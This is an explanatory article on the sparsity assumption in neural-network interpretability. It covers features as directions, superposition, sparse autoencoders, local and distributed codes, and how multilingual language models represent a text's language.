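# Sparse features in neural networks: what the assumption excludes and how many features it implies

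## What does it mean to say that a network's features are sparse?

The sparsity assumption is a working hypothesis in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The assumption is that a network's internal state is a sum of parts called features, and that only a few of the many possible features are present for any one input. When a language model reads a question about a dog, the features for dogs and questions would be active, along with perhaps a few dozen others, while the features for tax law and Korean poetry would stay at zero. Researchers use the assumption to break a network's state into pieces small enough to label, so it also affects what they find. It fits a property like mentioning a dog, which most texts don't do, better than a property like being in some language, which every text has.

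### Activation vectors and features

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. A list of d numbers can be treated as a point in a d-dimensional space. In language models, d ranges from a few hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. A language model produces a separate activation vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

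Single entries of the list are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are fixed patterns across all d numbers. A feature is a property or variable that the network represents, and most researchers assume that each feature corresponds to one direction. The term has been hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively chose one that they concede is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

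If features are directions, an activation vector x is a weighted sum of them:

x = z₁·a₁ + z₂·a₂ + … + zₘ·aₘ

Here m is the number of features, aᵢ is the direction of feature i (a list of d numbers), and zᵢ is the value of that feature on the current input, with zero meaning that the feature is absent. Many versions add a constant vector, the bias. The model is linear only in how it adds up the features. A feature's value can still be a complicated function of the input. For example, whether a text mentions a dog depends on its letters in a complicated way, and the network's earlier layers have to compute it.

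Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence that activation vectors add in this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, they ran an image network on a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one of both. The vectors for the elephant and the ball added up to roughly the vector for the combined picture. This held over ten such examples for the activation vectors, but not for the raw pixels.

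A small case shows what sparsity contributes. Take a layer with three dimensions and four features:

- music: a₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- question: a₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- person's name: a₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- dog: a₄ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

A question about a dog, with a value of 2 for "question" and 5 for "dog", gives x = 2·(0, 1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 2, 4). But the same vector can also be written as 3·a₁ + 2·a₂ + 4·a₃, which describes a question about music that names a person. Both sums are exact, as are infinitely many mixtures of the two. The linear model leaves this ambiguity whenever there are more features than dimensions. Under the sparsity assumption, we choose the description with two active features over the one with three. If the text was in fact a question about music that names a person, this choice is wrong.

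### Two senses of "sparse"

The active count, k, is the number of features that are nonzero on a given input. In the example, k is 2. Features are sparse in one sense if k is small on a typical input. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) defines the sparsity hypothesis this way, as the claim that a few features, far fewer than d, are enough to approximate a typical activation vector.

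The other sense concerns a single feature across many inputs. The feature's frequency, p, is the share of inputs on which it is not zero. A feature is sparse if p is small and dense if p is large. Elhage and colleagues use this sense when they define sparsity as the probability that a given feature is zero. The two senses are easy to conflate. Deng and colleagues, for example, argue that k is small because they expect most features to be active on few inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses separate symbols for the two quantities.

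One equation links them. The average active count equals the sum of all the frequencies:

average k = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

Even when every feature is rare, the number of features active on an input, k, can be large. A million features, each active on one input in ten thousand, give an average k of 100. Ten million such features give an average of 1,000, which is more than the number of dimensions in many small models. It is also possible for k to be small when some features are common. If five of a layer's 10,000 features are active on every input and the rest on one input in a thousand, the average k is about 15, which most researchers would call sparse.

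The average k can also hide large differences between inputs. If a thousand features are all active together on one input in a thousand and inactive otherwise, the average k is 1, but k is 1,000 on that one input.

Neuroscientists have separate names for the two senses. Population sparseness describes how many neurons respond to one stimulus, and lifetime sparseness describes how many stimuli one neuron responds to. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* computes both with a single formula:

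S = (1 − (average of r)² / (average of r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

The values of r are one neuron's responses to n stimuli for lifetime sparseness, and n neurons' responses to one stimulus for population sparseness. S is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero.

Which state of a feature counts as "active" is partly a matter of labelling. The Scholarpedia article *sparse coding* points out that if more than half of a set of on-off neurons are active on average, swapping the labels "active" and "inactive" brings the fraction below a half with no loss of information. The same is true of a yes-or-no feature. "Is not about dogs" is active on nearly every text, but it carries the same information as "is about dogs", and the bias can absorb the difference. Because relabelling can bring any larger fraction below a half, a yes-or-no feature is effectively densest when it is active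 on half the inputs.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than d features must therefore let some of their directions overlap, meaning that they are not exactly perpendicular. This is called superposition. The overlaps can be slight when d is large because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

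Overlap causes interference. In the example above, the simplest way to read off the value of "music" is to multiply x by a₁ entry by entry and add up the results. This gives 3, although the text has nothing to do with music. The whole 3 comes from the dog feature, which has a value of 5 and a direction that overlaps with the music direction by 0.6. If dogs come up in only one text in a thousand, this interference also occurs in only one text in a thousand, because the dog feature is zero in the rest.

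But rarity alone does not remove the error. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the network stores only their difference, h = z₁ − z₂. The decoder recovers z₁ as ReLU(h) and z₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is active. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, that happens with probability p².

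For p = 0.01, the expected squared error over both features is 2p², or 0.0002. Giving the whole dimension to feature 1 and always treating feature 2 as absent gives an expected squared error of 0.01, fifty times as much. Sharing the dimension has the lower error whenever p is below one half. The ReLU is essential to this result, because a purely linear readout of h never explains more than half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare they are.

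The example also shows that rarity helps only if it makes two features unlikely to be active on the same input. Low frequencies do this when features are independent, but not when the features always occur together. Shi and colleagues give a similar case with three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. A ReLU readout recovers any one feature exactly when it is active alone, but if all three are active at equal strength they cancel, and no decoder can tell the result from an input with no active features.

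### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network nobody knows the feature directions in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a long list. Each entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature of the original network. The SAE learns one direction for each latent, and these directions make up its dictionary.

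The SAE of Bricken and colleagues works as follows.

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and collect its activation vectors. They used 8 billion, from a layer of 512 neurons.
2. Subtract a learned bias b from the activation vector x.
3. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers for each latent, adds an offset cᵢ, and applies a ReLU. Latents with a negative total are set to zero and stay out of the description.
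4. The decoder multiplies the value of each latent by its direction in the dictionary, adds up the results, and adds b back. This gives the reconstruction x̂.
5. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two parts, one for the reconstruction error and one for the lack of sparsity.

In symbols, with fᵢ for the value of latent i, wᵢ for its encoder weights, vᵢ for its direction and n for the number of latents:

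fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁·v₁ + … + fₙ·vₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The last term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents (the ReLU has already made them non-negative), and λ sets its weight. The penalty replaces a count of the active latents, which changes only in whole-number jumps and so can't guide training that works by small adjustments. In the dog example, the L1 penalty favors the same description as counting does, since it is 2 + 5 = 7 for the dog description and 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 for the musician description. The directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer latents, by making its directions longer and its latent values smaller.

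The L1 penalty shrinks as latent values shrink, even when the same latents stay active, so the SAE tends to underestimate those values. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number per input across a batch, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

Mathematicians have stronger methods than this simple encoder for finding sparse descriptions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that those methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access. A single layer with a ReLU is closer to what the network's own layers can do. The argument is plausible, though Shi and colleagues report that later researchers repeated it without settling the question empirically.

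The researcher, rather than the network, sets the dictionary size n, which Bricken and colleagues varied from 512 to 131,072 for the same layer. The researcher also encourages sparsity by using a loss that rewards descriptions with few active latents, so a low active count in a trained SAE is weak evidence that the network's own variables are sparse. The reconstruction error at a given active count is stronger evidence because it measures how much of the activation vector a sparse description leaves out.

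### Where the assumption came from

The idea is older than language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that any one image can be described by a few descriptors out of a large set. They modelled small patches of landscape photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, and trained the patterns to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty on spread-out activity. One penalty they tried was the absolute value, the L1 term that SAEs later used. Most of the learned patterns were small oriented edges and stripes, much like those that simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to. The sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case relevant to superposition, in which there are more patterns than dimensions.

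Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied sparse coding to word meanings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. Language software of the time gave each word one fixed vector, so the vector for "tie" had to cover a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of tying. They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that such a vector is approximately a sum of vectors for the separate senses, each weighted by how often that sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.91 for a thousand pairs with vectors made by the GloVe method. They then described each word with at most five of about 2,000 shared directions, which they called atoms of discourse.

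The modern claim is slightly different. In the linear model of activations, the features in the sum are all present in the same input. A fixed vector for "tie" instead averages over all uses of the word, and the word's senses seldom apply at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* gave the assumption its current form in 2022. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse enough. Sparsity was a premise of these experiments, because the researchers built it into the data, and they wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model and describes sparsity by the average number of active features.

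SAEs for language models followed in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained them on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score each latent automatically, they had GPT-4 write a description of it from sample texts, then measured how well a language model could use the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The latents scored higher than individual neurons and the directions from two standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Bricken and colleagues published their larger study in October.

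### Claims about the world, the network and the reader

Three different claims go under the name of sparsity, and each can be true without the others.

One claim is about the world, that most properties of texts and images are rare. Elhage and colleagues support it with examples, noting that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. Anyone can check such statements by counting, without examining a network. But the result depends on which properties are counted. Every text has a language, a length and a degree of formality, and counting only properties like these would make the world look dense.

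A network's features are sparse if the variables it computes with are zero on most inputs. Rare properties in the inputs don't guarantee this. Danish and Dutch texts are both rare, for example, but a network could record these languages, and dozens of others, in a few numbers that are hardly ever zero. Determining whether a network's features are sparse requires measuring its activation vectors and running experiments that change them.

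Finally, a sparse description may simply be the easiest kind to read, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from the entries of ordinary word vectors, and 71% when they came from a sparse recoding of the same vectors. The recoding made the vectors more readable without changing the system that had produced them, so a readable list of latents does not show that the network uses those latents as its own variables. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they found similar features in different models and took this as a sign that features exist beyond any single model.

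## How does "which language" differ from "is it in English"?

Imagine a library in which every book has one of 10 languages, one of 20 subjects and one of 5 decades of publication. All combinations occur, so there are 1,000 kinds of book. A catalogue could describe an English physics book from the 1950s in three ways:

- by three variables: the language is English, the subject is physics and the decade is the 1950s
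- by yes-or-no properties: "is in English", "is about physics" and "is from the 1950s" are true, and the properties for all other languages, subjects and decades are false
- by one conjunction: "English physics book from the 1950s" is true, and the conjunctions for the other 999 kinds of book are false

These descriptions carry the same information, so any of them can be translated into the others without opening the book. They have 3, 35 and 1,000 entries because they differ in what they treat as a single feature. Language is a compositional feature, a variable that has a value for every book and combines freely with the other variables. "Is in English" is a specific feature, a yes-or-no property that is either active or zero. "English physics book from the 1950s" is a conjunction feature, a specific feature that requires several properties at once.

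### Values, combinations and exclusions

A catalogue could number the languages from 0 to 9, but 0 would stand for a language, such as Arabic, rather than the absence of one. "Is in English" has a natural zero, which applies to every book in another language.

Variables combine freely if every value of one makes sense with every value of the others. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a formal version of this from earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which two concepts W and Z are causally separable if the output Y(W = w, Z = z) is well defined for every pair of values w and z. A book's language and subject are causally separable, since a physics book can be in Korean or Icelandic. Language and "which dialect of German" are not, because a Korean book has no German dialect.

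*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) builds on the same framework. It treats a language concept as a variable that one could change while holding everything else fixed, and distinguishes it from a bilingual contrast such as English versus French. Each contrast covers only two of the library's ten languages, which form 45 such pairs, so a direction that separates English from French does not yet represent language in general.

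Variables that combine freely can still be correlated. A library may own far more law books in English than in Icelandic, even though law books can be written in either language. Correlation does make variables harder to tell apart, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using artificial sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They trained linear probes on the activation vectors of two language models, and made certain values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together more often in the training data. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, using learned weights, and outputs yes if the sum is high enough. The probes tracked the true labels about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well beyond that.

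Mueller and colleagues used a separate yes-or-no probe for each value, such as one each for positive, neutral and negative sentiment, because a variable with several values may not fit on a single direction. Splitting a variable this way produces features that exclude one another. If "is in English" is true of a book, the other nine language properties must be false. If it is false, each of the others becomes slightly more likely, rising from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9 when all languages are equally common. Neither answer changes the probability of any subject, as long as language and subject are independent. The 35 properties therefore form three groups with exactly one true property in each, but a plain list doesn't show which properties belong to the same group.

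A true conjunction describes the book completely, but what we learn about one conjunction doesn't carry over to others. Suppose the library keeps all its English books on the ground floor. With a language variable, or the property "is in English", we can state this as one rule. With conjunctions, we need 100 separate facts, one for each pairing of subject and decade, and nothing in the list marks them as related.

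Some features found in practice look like conjunctions. In Bricken and colleagues' published catalogue of latents, Wattenberg and Viégas (*Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, 2024) found one latent for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions in general.

### A specific feature can be dense

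"Specific" describes the form of a feature, while "sparse" describes how often it is active. Suppose 60% of the library's books are in English and one in a thousand is in Icelandic. "Is in English" and "is in Icelandic" are equally specific, but the first is dense and the second is sparse. Relabelling the first feature as "is not in English" doesn't make it much sparser, because it is still active on 40% of the books.

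How dense a feature is therefore depends on the collection. Shi and colleagues give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features. On a French news site, the French feature would be active on nearly every page, and only the dog feature would be sparse.

A conjunction is never more common than its rarest part, so it can be sparse even if one of its parts is dense. If 60% of the library's books are in English, 5% are about physics, 20% are from the 1950s, and the three properties are independent, then English physics books from the 1950s make up 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.6% of the library.

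A variable can also be sparse. Musical key has 24 values in the usual Western system, but only sheet music has a key, so the variable would have no value for most items in a general library. Language is dense because it applies to everything in the library, however many values it can take.

### Four codes for coloured shapes

The library's three descriptions are lists that a person could write. A network has to store the same information in neurons, where the choice of features affects what later neurons can do with it. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses four ways of storing coloured shapes, taken from a 1989 article by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Each neuron is either on or off. A later neuron can add up their values using any weights it has learned, and fires if the total passes a threshold.

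With four colours (red, green, black and white) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star), the codes could look like this:

| Code | Number of neurons | Neurons that fire for a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | the "green square" neuron |
| Semi-local | 8 | "green" and "square" |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | A and B for green, D and E for square |
| Highly distributed | 4 | an arbitrary pattern, such as the first and fourth |

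#### Local

The local code has one neuron for each coloured shape, so its features are conjunctions of colour and shape. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. They thought this approach was so natural that many people assumed it was the best use of parallel hardware.

It is the most flexible of the four codes for a later neuron, which can pick out any set of coloured shapes by giving a positive weight to each member. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent several objects at once, such as a red circle and a green square. But it does not generalize to new combinations. A later neuron that has learned to respond to red circles, squares and triangles will not automatically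 respond to its first red star, because the star activates a neuron that was inactive during the learning.

#### Semi-local

The semi-local code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so two neurons fire for every object. Their features are specific, like "is in English" and "is about physics". A later neuron can detect any colour, any shape, or any group of colours. It can also detect a single combination, such as a red star, by giving "red" and "star" a weight of 1 each and setting the threshold at 1.5.

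What it can't do is pick out black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. The total for an object is the weight of its colour plus the weight of its shape, so

(black + circle) + (white + triangle) = (black + triangle) + (white + circle).

If both objects on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too.

This limit can mislead researchers who look for the wrong variable in a real network. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead had to tell the stones of the player to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). A stone is black if it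 is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. This rule has the same form as black circles and white triangles, so a linear probe can't read a stone's color from a code that stores "whose stone" and "whose turn" separately.

The semi-local code extends to new combinations. A later neuron that has learned to respond to "red" will respond to the first red star, because the star activates the same "red" neuron as other red shapes. If activations can take intermediate values, the code can also represent colours between the ones it has neurons for. However, it does not record which colour belongs to which shape, so a red circle with a green square activates the same four neurons as a red square with a green circle. Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point about adding feature vectors, with the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck.

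#### Semi-distributed

The semi-distributed code also represents colour and shape separately, but the colours share neurons with each other, and so do the shapes. For example, green could activate neurons A and B, red B and C, black A and C, and white none. A single neuron then has no clear meaning, since B is on for both green and red. Olah therefore treats directions as the features, with A + B standing for green and D + E for square. A + B is 2 for green objects and at most 1 for all others, so a threshold of 1.5 separates green objects from all others.

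A later neuron can read every colour and shape in this way, and what it has learned about green also applies to a green star. It fails on the black circles and white triangles for the same reason as before. The savings depend on only one colour appearing at a time, because a green and a red object shown together would switch on A, B and C, and so would a green and a black one.

#### Highly distributed

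The highly distributed code gives each of the 16 coloured shapes one of the 16 on-off patterns of four neurons. A later neuron can detect any one coloured shape by giving a weight of 1 to the neurons that should be on and −1 to those that should be off. Detecting a group of coloured shapes is much harder. The 16 objects can be divided in 65,536 ways into those that should make a later neuron fire and those that shouldn't. The local code allows all of these divisions, while four on-off neurons allow only 1,882. If the patterns are assigned at random, the chance that a later neuron can pick out a given colour is about 1 in 20. The pattern for a new combination also need not resemble the patterns for combinations with the same colour or shape, so nothing learned about red carries over to a new red shape.

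Olah argues that Thorpe's codes differ in two separate respects, although their names suggest a single scale from local to distributed. The two respects are composition, in which several features together represent an object, and superposition. The local code has neither, the semi-local code has only composition, the highly distributed code has only superposition, and the semi-distributed code has some of both. The features of the highly distributed code are conjunctions, as in the local code. Olah thinks composition and superposition compete for a layer's limited room, though sparse features allow a mixture.

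The highly distributed code is so hard to read because it assigns patterns to whole conjunctions without regard to their parts. The small number of neurons is not the cause, since four neurons could also store the colour in the first two and the shape in the last two, with a different pair of on-off values for each colour. A later neuron could then read off any single colour, and the code would extend to new combinations.

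### When a probe finds "red"

A researcher could train a linear probe to detect red objects perfectly in the local code, because the probe would give a positive weight to each of the four neurons for red objects. But Olah doesn't think this code should be understood as having a "red" feature. The four neurons have nothing in common except that the researcher, who already knew about colours, grouped them together. Similarly, a probe could find "is in English" in a network that has only conjunctions such as "English physics book from the 1950s".

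Leaving some combinations out of the training data can tell the codes apart. If the probe is trained without red stars, nothing in training makes its weight on the red-star neuron positive, so it will miss red stars in the local code but not in the semi-local one. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) applied a test of this kind to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. A cue on a screen signalled whether the monkey should repeat its previous choice or switch. Each rule had two cues, a rectangle and a square.

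Both monkeys did the task equally well, but the test gave opposite results for them. While the cue was on the screen, a decoder could read the rule from the first monkey's neurons, but when it was trained on some conditions and tested on others, it did no better than chance. The shape of the cue did carry over to new conditions. In the second monkey, only the rule carried over. The first monkey's result shows that a variable in a real brain, like "red" in the local code, can be readable without having a common format across conditions.

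The format can also change with experience. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that distinguished two contexts signalled by blue and green did not at first distinguish the same contexts when pink and khaki signalled them. The correlation between the neurons' context selectivity under the two colour pairs was −0.15, which was not significant. After learning, it was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one colour pair worked on the other.

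If features are in superposition, failing the test is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on artificial data in which certain features occurred together, then tested the probes on held-out combinations. The probes could be perfect on combinations from training and fail on new ones, even though the features were present as directions in both. A method that knew the true directions and searched for a sparse description of each input recovered the features almost perfectly.

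However, passing the test doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Probing alone can't establish that, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke it down into SAE latents. It ranked the latents by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's behaviour, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off latents that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off the same number of latents that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random latents.

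## How do language models represent the language of a text?

A multilingual language model has to keep track of a text's language, at least so that it can continue a French sentence in French. It could use one variable with a value for every text, a separate yes-or-no feature for each language, or features for conjunctions such as "French question about opposites". A probe could succeed under any of these schemes, so experiments that change a model's activation vectors and check what it then writes are more informative. These experiments show that language and content combine fairly freely in the middle layers, so the model can't rely on conjunctions alone. It is harder to tell whether it represents language with one variable or a set of yes-or-no features.

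### One question in three languages

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each of its latents reads from one layer and helps predict what that layer and later ones compute. The transcoder let the researchers estimate how strongly each latent influenced other latents and the model's answer.

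The computation had three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (smallness) and the language. In all three languages, latents for opposites and smallness led to latents for largeness, and the language latents then helped select the right word. Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

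The researchers then replaced one part at a time:

- **Operation:** They replaced the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- **Operand:** They replaced the latents for "small" with latents for "hot", also from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the question.
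- **Language:** They replaced the latents for one language with those for another. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

Latents from an English prompt produced a Chinese synonym, as we would expect if language combines freely with the other variables. They would not have done so if the model had only conjunctions such as "synonym in English". But the synonym swap required setting the latents to six times their normal values, which suggests that they capture only part of what the model uses.

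The language latents were less general, because they were conjunctions of a language and a context. Some signalled an opening quotation mark in a particular language, and others signalled the beginning of a document in that language. English also had a special role. The latents for largeness had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations. The translations depended more on latents for saying a word in a particular language.

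The researchers measured how general the sharing was by dividing the number of latents active in both a paragraph and its translation by the number active in either. The overlap was low near the input and output and higher in between, and the proportion shared was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, later found that the overlap rises with the length of the text. One explanation they offer is that spurious activations dominate the measure, so the exact proportions are weaker evidence than the swaps.

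The pattern across layers does appear elsewhere. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Latents were more specific to one language in the early and late layers and more widely shared across languages in the middle layers. This held whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of the training text. Their four-layer models did not show this pattern.

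Other experiments separate content from language without using latents. *RomanLens* (2025) describes a test in which Dumas and colleagues took activation vectors from prompts that translate "elephant" and inserted them in a prompt that translates "sun" from French to Hindi. When the vectors came from the earlier layers, the model's most likely answer was the Hindi word for elephant. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports a similar result for certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Copying these heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one changed the concept but not the output language.

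*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the output language. Within each model, at 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the same heads mattered for French, German, Italian and Spanish. This suggests that these languages share a mechanism for passing on the output language. But one head can carry several separate features, so the languages may not share a feature even if they share heads. All four are also European languages written in the Latin alphabet, so the result may not extend to other languages.

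### Latents for single languages

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found latents for particular scripts and languages, including one for Arabic script. That latent is weak evidence of a language feature, because it may respond only to the characters. The team also found many latents for a conjunction of one token and one context, such as "the" in mathematical text. Their model had only one layer, so it had no middle layers in which a more general representation could form.

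In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such latents respond to more than individual words. They studied Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the same sentences in ten languages. For each language, they ranked latents by their average value in that language minus their average value in the other nine. For most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest.

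They then placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. The Spanish latent was more active on these nouns than when they stood alone, and the French or Korean latent was less active. The effect was larger for French nouns than for Korean nouns. The latents therefore depend on the surrounding text as well as the word, and their values change by degrees.

Deng and colleagues switched off a latent by removing the part of the activation vector that lies along its direction. Removing the top two latents for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and affected other languages much less. However, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents, and removing the French latents in some layers also made the model worse at predicting Spanish text.

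Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for latents that were active in all 100 sample sentences in a language, then discarded those that were also consistently active on random token sequences. Usually fewer than five remained for each language. Removing a language's top two latents again harmed the model only in that language, except that removing the English latents had almost no effect.

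Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is entangled with general concepts. Alternatively, English may be the default, which the model uses when the latents for other languages are zero. This would fit the special role of English in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it would make the representation more like a set of yes-or-no features than a variable with English as one of many values. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

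The largest search covered 15 languages and about two million latents across the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and at least 98% of texts in one language, and less than half as often in any other. They found 540, an average of 2.25 per language in each layer. Another 503 met the frequency thresholds but were shared between languages, and related languages such as Russian and Bulgarian shared more of them.

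These latents are few, but they are often active when their language is present. Harrasse and colleagues found some that were active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. If that language makes up a fifth of all text, such a latent is active on 10–20% of all tokens, so it is specific but not very sparse. The searches tend to find frequent latents, though, because their selection rules exclude latents that are active only occasionally within a language.

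Suppressing the latents found by Andrylie and colleagues mainly harmed predictions in the target language, but it could also harm English performance on XWinograd, a reasoning test in which a model chooses which of two options a pronoun refers to. Suppressing the Japanese latents in every layer lowered English accuracy from 81% to 52%, close to chance, while suppressing them only in layers 3 to 13 had almost no effect. The method subtracts a fixed amount along each latent's direction even where the latent is zero, so it may push activation vectors for English text into unnatural positions.

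The number of latents per language also depends on the SAE's training data. English made up 74% of this data, and German, French, Spanish and Italian made up the rest. These five languages had fewer single-language latents than the others. Some English latents were specific to a style of writing. In the last layer, for example, one responded to conversation and narrative, and another to formal or factual text. The SAE may have divided English into narrower features because so much of its training data was English.

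### Grammar across languages

If language combines freely with other variables, a model should be able to use the same plural feature in French and German. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a model trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which supports 23 languages. They trained linear probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in each language, then found the 32 SAE latents that most influenced each probe.

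For the same concept, these sets of latents overlapped by up to 50% across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average performance on Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%.

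They also changed one latent at a time while Llama translated sentences. This often changed the intended property, for example from present to past tense, and rarely affected the other grammatical properties they checked. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense, and many required setting the latent well above the values it takes naturally.

The sets of latents for two grammatical values overlapped by 13.9% on average, but those for masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words, such as the French pronoun "il", express both at once. A model can therefore share representations of grammar across languages while partly combining gender with number.

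### A language subspace

Some researchers look for a language subspace instead of separate latents. This subspace is a small set of dimensions that contains the differences between languages. One method averages the activation vectors for each language and finds the main directions in which the averages differ. In *When Less Language is More* (2025), removing these directions from the vectors of a Qwen model moved the other languages towards English.

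Eleven averages can differ in at most ten directions, just as two points differ along one line. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much such a subspace contains, using mathematics problems in 11 languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They subtracted the activation vector for a problem in one language from the vector for its translation. For the resulting difference v, they calculated the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace:

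ρ = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The value of ρ ranges from 0, when the subspace contains none of the difference, to 1, when it contains all of it. On a set of school-level problems, the share of the difference captured by ten dimensions was lowest about halfway through each model or slightly later, at only 24–46%. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, on a different set of problems, increasing the number of dimensions from ten to a hundred raised the share from 48% to 74%.

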